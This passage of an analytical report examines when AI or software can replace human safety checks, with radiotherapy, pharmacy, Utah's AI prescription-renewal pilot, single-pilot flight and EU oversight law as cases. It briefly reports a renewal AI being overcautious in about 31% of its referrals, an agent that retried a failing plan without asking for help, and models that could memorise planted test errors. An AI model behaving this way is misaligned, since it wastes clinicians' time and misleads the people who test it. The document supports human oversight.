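3. How much harm would a missed error do?
4. Could someone find and correct the error later?

If the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes, software should usually do the step. The margin check is one example. The clinic had written down its standard and the user had entered the margin on a form, so software was better suited to the check than the physicists who were asked to measure margins.

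If nobody can write down what is correct, the step needs judgement, either from a person or from a learned model that the clinic has tested on that judgement. If the information isn't in the record, the clinic has to start recording it or have someone ask, because better software won't help. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* found that a daily meeting to review outlines caught errors before the planner started work.

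Language models let software extract more from a record, which partly answers Chen's objection about free text. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues (2026) used one to identify which part of the body was to be treated from doctors' notes, but they evaluated it on only 52 notes.

The possible harm determines how much checking a step deserves. Let *e* be the chance that an item is wrong, *m* the chance that software misses the error, and *c* the chance that a person then catches it. Adding a person prevents

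*e* × *m* × *c*

errors per plan. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of plans have a wrongly named beam, software misses 1% of these, and a person would catch half of the rest. The person prevents one error in 4,000 plans. Now suppose that 0.1% of plans overlook earlier radiotherapy, software misses half of these, and a person would again catch half of the rest. That also prevents one error in 4,000 plans. If each check takes two minutes, either one costs 133 hours per error prevented. Few clinics would spend that much time to correct a beam's name, but many would to avoid a serious overdose.

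The treatment determines whether anyone can correct the error later. MPPG 11.a recommends a further chart review at least every five fractions, so a clinic may discover an error early in a long course and adjust the remaining doses. A patient who receives the whole dose in one session has no such protection, so the same step may need a second person.

| Step | Can someone write down what is correct? | Is the information in the record? | Harm from a miss | Suggested division |
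|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam names follow the clinic's rules | Yes | Yes | Usually small | Software alone |
| Beam angles match in both computer systems | Yes | Yes | Possibly severe | Software on every plan, with regular tests of the software |
| Margin around the target | Yes, apart from deliberate exceptions | Yes | Part of the tumour may get too little radiation | Software compares it with the default, and a doctor explains any difference |
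| Earlier radiotherapy | Yes | Not always | Severe and hard to undo | Software searches the records, and a person asks the patient |
| Outline of the tumour | Only partly | Yes, on the scan | Severe | A person judges it, and software looks for gaps |

As the table shows, it is often best to split a single step between software and a person. For example, software can detect that a margin differs from the default, but a doctor has to judge whether there is a good reason for the difference.

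Someone also needs time to look at the whole plan without a list, because sorting the listed items doesn't address Chen's point about errors nobody foresaw. In the study by Court and colleagues, the physicists raised problems the researchers had not planted, including a plan that didn't allow for the density of an artificial hip. The time software saves on comparisons could go towards this review.

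### Sending only some cases to people

The work can also be divided by case instead of by step. In routing by confidence, software checks every plan, clears those for which its confidence score is high, and sends the rest to a person. The Swedish breast-screening trial did something similar when it used an AI's risk score to decide which mammograms two radiologists would read.

Take an invented example in which 20 of 1,000 plans are wrong. If people read all 1,000 and miss 20% of the errors, 4 bad plans get through. Now suppose software clears 700 plans, including 2 bad ones, and people read the other 300, which contain the remaining 18. If people miss a share *m* of those 18, the number that get through is

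2 + 18*m*.

This is less than 4 only if *m* is below 2/18, or about 11%. People would have to miss errors at roughly half their previous rate.

| How people review the 300 plans | Share of the 18 errors missed | Bad plans that get through |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 20% | 5.6 |
| More carefully | 10% | 3.8 |
| Two people, with independent misses | 4% | 2.7 |
| Two people, with "high" dependence in the nuclear formulas | 12% | 4.2 |

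So routing makes the result worse if people work as they did before, even though only 0.3% of the plans the software cleared were wrong, compared with 2% of all plans. Routing helps only if people use some of the time saved to review the remaining plans better. Two people could each read all 300, which would take 600 readings instead of 1,000, but this would not be enough if the second person tended to miss the same errors as the first.

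People might do better on the 300 plans without a second reader. One in 17 of these plans is wrong, instead of one in 50 before, which gives reviewers more reason to stay alert, and the software may indicate what to look at. But the software may also have removed the easy plans and left reviewers with the hardest ones.

Better reviewing also cannot catch errors in the plans the software clears. If the software had cleared 4 bad plans instead of 2, even perfect reviewers could only have matched the old result. And if the 2 errors it cleared were the most dangerous of the 20, splitting the work could do more harm than having people read every plan, even though fewer errors got through. Some plans, such as those that deliver the whole dose in one session, should therefore go to a person however confident the software is.

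### Can language models' stated confidence support this?

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. For routing, the score has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It also helps if the score is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But a model that gave each of the 1,000 plans a score of 98% would be perfectly calibrated, since 980 are correct, and its scores still wouldn't help in choosing which 300 to review.

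*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, gives a reason to doubt these scores. It argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

Models vary a great deal in how reliable their confidence ratings are. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly calibrated, so its ratings were useful for routing, but 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with the highest rating. If a plan checker had the same weakness and cleared everything it rated 5, it would let through 16 of the 20 bad plans in the example. Predicting refusals is very different from checking plans, so this shows only that a clinic has to test the model it uses.

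A clinic may be able to correct scores that are consistently too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models differed from their accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. The researchers used a separate set of questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level were right, and adjusting the scores to match reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 3.2 points. This correction brings scores closer to accuracy overall, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score.

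A correction may also not work on new kinds of case. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites evidence that models' ability to assess their own answers doesn't transfer reliably between tasks, and that calibration is often worse in languages other than English. A clinic would need to retest a threshold that worked for prostate plans before using it for lung plans.

Other signals may work better than asking the model how confident it is. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a paper on exam marking, cites a comparison of small models in which measures taken from inside the model were better for routing than its stated confidence. It also describes earlier work in which sending the less certain answers to human markers eliminated serious errors on about half of the test data.

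Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately, for instance by rewarding well-calibrated answers. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this works less well if a model starts out giving nearly the same confidence score every time, because the training then has few different scores to reward. The paper addresses this by first teaching the model to use a wider range of scores.

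It matters what a confidence score refers to, whatever its source. A model could assign a 99% probability that a plan matches its prescription without checking whether the prescription suits the patient. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems for science, and adds that deciding which cases to send to a person requires weighing uncertainty against the cost of human review.

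### Models that learn when to defer

A low score shows that the model may be wrong, but not that a person would do better. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a case and the available person has a 60% chance, passing the case to that person makes an error more likely. A method called learning to defer takes this into account. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a system that learns from labelled examples which cases to send to which expert, either a person or another model.

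Most of this work assumes that a person is equally reliable all the time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops that assumption because people get tired. Its system uses the person's recent results to predict their reliability on the next case. It might therefore send fewer plans to a physicist late on a Friday, which is one of the situations that worried Clouser. But the system needs data on whether the physicist's recent decisions were right, and a clinic often won't find that out for a long time, if ever. Seeded errors could supply some of the missing results.

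Radiotherapy agents built on language models already have to decide whether to submit a plan or ask for review. *OpenGray* (2026) tested these decisions on head-and-neck cases, some of which had dose goals that no plan could meet. Two systems using a model called Terra made the right decision 95.4% and 92.1% of the time. But when the goals were impossible because structures overlapped, detecting the problem required arithmetic on the patient's anatomy, and the systems asked for review in only 50% and 25% of cases.

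High overall accuracy therefore hid poor performance on the cases that most needed a person. In the sorting questions, the record contained both the dose goals and the anatomy, so arithmetic could prove that the goals conflicted. An ordinary program could run that calculation on every case and call a person when it finds a conflict, without relying on the model to detect it. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a plan checker that divides the work this way, using fixed rules to test the doses and a language model to explain the results.

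*OpenGray* also examined records from an agent in clinical use. In four of its 39 runs, the plan failed the same goal at every attempt. The agent reported the failure each time but kept trying, because its designers had given it no way to stop and ask for help.

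## What evidence would justify removing a human check?

Anyone who wants to remove a human check should have to show that the new arrangement lets through no more harmful errors than the old one does in practice. They should also say who will take over the check's other functions, such as getting a team to talk or giving a junior nurse the standing to object, or admit that these will be lost. The burden of proof falls on them because patients and passengers bear the risk, and because once a check is gone, nobody records what it would have caught.

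A comparison of human and software checks has to weight errors by the harm they do. Staff at a hypothetical pharmacy make 400 labelling errors and 10 tenfold overdoses a year. Human checkers miss 30% of the labelling errors and 10% of the overdoses, so 120 bad labels and one overdose reach patients. Software that misses 5% of the labelling errors and 30% of the overdoses would cut the total from 121 to 23, but three overdoses would reach patients instead of one.

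No test can prove that two arrangements are exactly as safe as each other. The organisation therefore has to decide in advance how much worse a result it could tolerate, as the MASAI researchers did when they set a margin of 20% for interval cancers. The margin should be much narrower for overdoses than for misprinted labels.

### How much testing it takes

A machine that catches every error in a test may have been lucky. If it misses a share *p* of errors, its chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

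(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an AI system catches all 300 errors in a test, the result supports a miss rate below about 1%. Catching all 30,000 errors in a larger test supports a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the system misses one error, the test must include more than half as many errors again to support the same rate.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if the machine misses none | Errors needed if it misses one |
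|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 46 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

A test that requires a perfect score can reject a good machine. A machine that misses 0.2% of errors has a 55% chance of catching all 300 errors in a test. If the test instead has 1,000 errors and allows up to four misses, the same machine has a 95% chance of passing, and a pass is still evidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

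The size of the test also depends on how good the human check is. If people miss 20% of errors, a test with 300 errors can show with 95% confidence that a machine does better, even if the machine misses 48 of them. If people miss only 1 in 1,000, the machine would have to catch about 3,000 in a row for the same confidence. Weak checks are therefore the easiest to replace, provided someone has measured their miss rate.

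When AI does the task itself, *n* is the number of finished items, and someone has to independently confirm that each one is right. To show that fewer than 1 dose in 10,000 is wrong, a hospital would have to verify 30,000 doses and find no errors. To show that an accident happens in fewer than 1 case in 100,000, it would need 300,000 cases without one. Few organisations can run a test that large, so for rare disasters they have to rely mainly on a physical or logical reason why the accident can't happen, as with the vincristine minibag.

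### Planting errors on purpose

Ordinary work produces few errors to learn from. A pharmacy that prepares 200 doses a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes one error every five days, so it would need just over four years to collect 300. The pharmacy would also learn only about errors somebody caught or that caused visible harm. If the pharmacist and the software both miss an error, it appears in neither record, and the pharmacist and software both seem more accurate than they are.

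Seeded errors, which someone plants in the work to see whether a check catches them, avoid both problems. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who notices it presses a button and learns that the image was artificial, and one who misses it gets a message afterwards. The airport can measure how often each screener detects a threat, and screeners get regular practice at spotting items that rarely appear in real luggage. A pharmacy that planted two errors a day would have its 300 in five months. A named person would have to remove each error before it could reach a patient.

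Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors a check misses. If a check catches 270 of 300 seeded errors (90%) and 45 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which it missed about 5.

That estimate assumes real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder, because people can plant only the kinds of error they think of. A screener with a perfect score on a library of threat images might not recognise a new kind of bomb. Screeners can also learn to recognise the library's images, and a model can learn them far more thoroughly if its developer trains it on them.

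The 3/*n* formula has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the errors that matter. If a model treats misplaced decimal points the same way every time, testing it on 300 prescriptions with that error is nearly the same as repeating one trial 300 times. A perfect score would show that the model catches misplaced decimal points, but it would be very little evidence that the model catches doses calculated from the wrong patient's weight.

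Test designers can widen the range of planted errors by using other organisations' incident reports and by asking outsiders to try to get a bad item past the check. When testing people, they should plant errors sparingly. A nurse who meets a planted error every hour will probably be more alert than she is in an ordinary week, so the test would overstate how well the human check works.

### Removing the check in stages

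Seeded errors can't reproduce everything that happens in real work, so an organisation should also withdraw the human check gradually.

Gathering this evidence can begin with a shadow trial, in which the machine checks the same live work as the staff but nobody sees its output. The trial shows how the machine handles incomplete records and odd cases, and it measures the human check on the same items. The output has to stay hidden because seeing it would prime the pharmacist's own check. Comparing the two sets of results reveals only disagreements, so someone should also recheck a random sample of the items that both passed.

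Shadow running can't show how people will behave once the check is gone. A junior doctor who leaves the duration off prescriptions because the pharmacist will ring back may keep doing so after the pharmacist's check is removed. Partial release tests this by dropping the human check for some of the work, preferably where errors do little harm and can be corrected later. If a hospital chooses at random which wards drop the check, it can compare them with the wards that keep it.

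After release, people should keep auditing a random sample, but a small sample can take a long time to reveal rare errors. Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. About 12 harmful prescriptions will go out in a year, and auditing 10% of all prescriptions gives about a 70% chance of catching at least one of them, assuming the auditor recognises every harmful prescription in the sample. Auditing 5% gives about a 45% chance. The service could improve its chances by auditing a larger share of prescriptions for the most dangerous drugs.

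The organisation should decide before release what result would bring the human check back, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain each error away. Suppose it audits 1,000 items a year, accepts 1 harmful error in 1,000, and restores the check if the audit finds four or more. If the error rate stays at the accepted level, the organisation will restore the check by chance in about 2% of years. If the rate rises fivefold, it will restore the check in about 74% of years.

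A trigger for restoring a human check is useless if nobody can still do the check. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion piece, suggests asking how the organisation would cope without its AI safety systems for thirty days, and recommends rehearsing that situation. A hospital that has redeployed its second checkers might be unable to restore the check for months.

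An update to the model can make much of the earlier evidence irrelevant, because the new version is in effect a new checker. Before staff rely on a new version, the organisation should test it on a set of seeded errors that the supplier has never seen. If the results differ from the old version's in ways that matter, the new version should go back to running in shadow. Retesting is much easier with software than with people, since no hospital could ask a nurse to work through 30,000 stored cases every time the procedure changed. But the hospital needs to know when the model has changed, so the contract should require the supplier to report every change.

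### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

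A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system looks up the latest prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces doctors' review of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

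Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the contract requires 250 patients in total. The contract lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals for each class would mean 2,250 reviews. If patients asked for every drug equally often, only about six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of the five drugs listed as anticoagulants or antiplatelets, which reduce clotting. Finding no errors in 250 patients would support only an overall error rate below 1.2%, and six or seven patients can't show much about these drugs. One critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such drugs can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding.

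Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months, from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who thought this was appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31% of the time. The state has started an independent review.

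These percentages give a rough idea of the AI's sensitivity and specificity. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would approve 720, and the first doctor would want more information about 65 of them. The AI would pass the other 280 on to a doctor, and 193 of those would need attention and 87 wouldn't. If the first doctor was always right, the AI would have caught 193 of the 258 requests that needed attention, a sensitivity of about 75%, and its specificity would be about 88%.

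A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, and often disagreed with the first. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97% and estimated sensitivity to about 90%. But this procedure could only raise these figures. A second review of the renewals the first doctor had approved might have lowered them, but none was reported. The first doctors were also reviewing decisions the AI had already made, so some of their agreement may have come from automation bias.

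The contract requires Doctronic to measure agreement but sets no pass mark. Utah does set pass marks in a separate pilot, in which the company Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions, which they review before they take effect, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both miss the first mark, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

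Legion's pass marks are still fairly loose. Four disagreements in 250 would pass, although the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6%. Nine in 1,000 would also pass, and the true rate could then be as high as about 1.6%. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how serious the disagreements are. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic's disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also reports that outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities.

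In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that a renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. The AI asks about most of these things but can't adjust a dose. The contract partly leaves that job to clinicians by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing one.

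The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) gives as the reason that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. It also says the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The state could use that power more easily if the benchmarks were numerical. It did remove some drugs from the pilot's list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

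In October, doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). So the pilot has produced evidence about how often doctors agree with the AI, but none about what happens when they don't check its decisions. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will sample only 10% of cases in the next phase, but the contract calls for them to review all 1,000.

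One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often it had been overcautious. Tuning would reduce the 87 unnecessary referrals in every 1,000 requests, but it could increase the 65 approvals that a doctor questioned. The contract's phases depend on the number of patients, so a version tuned after the first 250 patients might never go through the same review.

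Utah has since approved pilots that reduce the doctor's role in other work. In one that began on 5 October, Nolla Health's app prescribes eight topical acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 each week, and then spot-checks at least 10% a month. The smaller batches are easier to defend because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Two other companies need written approval from regulators, not just a completed batch, before they reduce human oversight.

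### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights, one pilot should fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Airlines would then need fewer pilots per flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at work throughout. The study, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on interviews, a large survey and two flight-simulator experiments.

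Pilots can already take turns napping in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the manufacturers' proposal, one pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours. The returning pilot would need a longer briefing, and an incomplete one could leave the crew misunderstanding the state of the flight. In the simulator, crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an emergency cut the rest period short.

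The simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance. But few pilots took part, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, so this result is weak evidence of safety. Rutten and colleagues also couldn't estimate how much the new cockpit systems would help, because the manufacturers hadn't provided the details.

According to IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, the study concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the same conclusion about flying with only one pilot on board, and that EASA wants more research and new technology before going further. IFALPA, whose members' jobs are at stake, goes beyond the study and argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot.

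The study left two pilots in the cockpit because those proposing the change had not shown that flying with one was safe, although it did not prove that one pilot is more dangerous. The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to remove a check. Here, the missing details counted against removal instead of leaving the question open.

The second pilot also takes over if the other collapses, which no checklist can do. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue and the loss of cross-checking among the risks that today's cockpits can't adequately reduce. Even if a machine caught every error the second pilot catches, it would still have to be able to land the aircraft or wake someone who could.

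### Human oversight in European law

The European Union has settled part of the question by law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (a term the article uses), override the system's output and stop it.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, this is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified. Police, border, migration and asylum work is exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it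 may not apply in some of the cases where a wrong match would do most harm.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply to uses such as biometric identification from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The word "separately" should stop one person from copying the other. But both people start from the match the machine proposed, which may bias them toward confirming it. An agency could test how well they check by occasionally giving them a match it knows is false, such as the face of a volunteer who resembles someone in the database. If both people confirmed most of these false matches, the agency would be complying with the law but getting little protection.

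Article 14 also contains no procedure for dropping the second person if evidence shows that one is enough. This protects against an organisation that overstates its results to cut costs, but a human check could remain compulsory for years after it had stopped helping.

### Who is responsible when nobody signs?

A doctor can lose their licence for signing a prescription carelessly. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract with the state, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The contract makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Harmed patients can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time. But a lawsuit compensates a patient only after the harm, and the patient has to discover that the renewal caused it.

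Putting a person's name on the output doesn't solve this. HealthDay reports that each of Nolla's acne prescriptions will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription. After the initial batch, a patient may already be using the medication before any doctor looks at the prescription, if one ever does. The named clinician would then be responsible for a decision they had no chance to stop.

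Spreading responsibility can also weaken checking. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of omission and commission when using automation, while merely complying with procedures did not reduce these errors. If a company, a hospital and an auditor each assume that another has tested the software, it may go untested.

A better arrangement would make one person, such as the chief pharmacist in a hospital, responsible for the check as a whole instead of for each item. That person would approve the seeded-error tests, see the audit results, be told about every model update and have the authority to restore the human check without asking whoever benefits from the savings. They could fairly be blamed for releasing an untested version or ignoring a trigger, but not for missing one bad dose among thousands they never saw. The supplier would remain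 responsible for defects and for disclosing changes.

### The cost of refusing a better check

Keeping an inferior human check also harms people. If human checkers let through 100 harmful errors a year and a machine would let through 60, each year of further testing means 40 more harmful errors than if the machine had taken over. The victims are hard to identify because each error looks like an ordinary human failure, not the result of a decision to wait. Occupational Health & Safety's essay, which mostly warns about the dangers of relying on AI, still calls it poor stewardship to refuse the technology's benefits on principle.

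This is a strong argument for adding the machine but a weaker one for removing the person. A hospital that added the machine and kept its human checkers might let through fewer than 60 errors. Removing the checkers saves lives only if they make the combined result worse, for example by overruling correct warnings, or if their time would do more good elsewhere. The second condition is plausible where staff are scarce. The nurses in the Australian study spent a lot of time on mandatory double checks that had no clear effect on errors.

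Doctronic makes a similar case for its pilot. In its proposal to the state, the company notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary-care doctors in at least part of the county. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These are the company's figures, and they don't show how many of those patients automated renewal would help.

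Utah acknowledges in its update that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it put safety first and left most outcome measures for later phases. The contract's measures for the last phase include patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. To compare the risk of removing the doctor with the harm of keeping one, the state would also have to measure how many patients no longer run out of their drugs, and how many of those would otherwise have become ill.
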